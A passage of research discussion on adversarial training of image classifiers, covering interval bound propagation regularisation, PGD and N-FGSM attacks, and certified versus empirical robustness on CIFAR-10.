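The experiment would also have to vary the training attack. With a single-step attack, an interval term can raise adversarial accuracy just by preventing catastrophic overfitting. If the term still helps when the attack is so strong that further steps make no difference, the regularisation itself improves robustness. One encouraging result is that, at 24/255, adding the interval term to five-step PGD raised adversarial accuracy from 11.47% to 16.45%. At 8/255, a comparison of ten-step PGD with and without a small interval term is still missing.

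True robust accuracy is the hardest part to measure. At low weights, attacks fail on many images that no verifier can certify, so the weight that seems best for robustness could be an artefact of weak attacks. One solution is to start with networks small enough for branch and bound to determine whether almost every image is robust at every weight. Depth changes how much interval regularisation reduces accuracy, so the experiment would then need to be repeated on larger networks to see whether the two weights shift.

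De Palma and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. They varied the weight at 20/255 for PreActResNet18 and CNN7 and recorded natural accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the share of images that IBP could certify. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, a weight that prevented catastrophic overfitting reduced natural accuracy only a little, but the weight with the highest adversarial accuracy reduced it considerably more. They used the short schedule and N-FGSM throughout. Because they verified only with IBP, the sweep doesn't show how many of the images that withstood attacks could have been certified with branch and bound.
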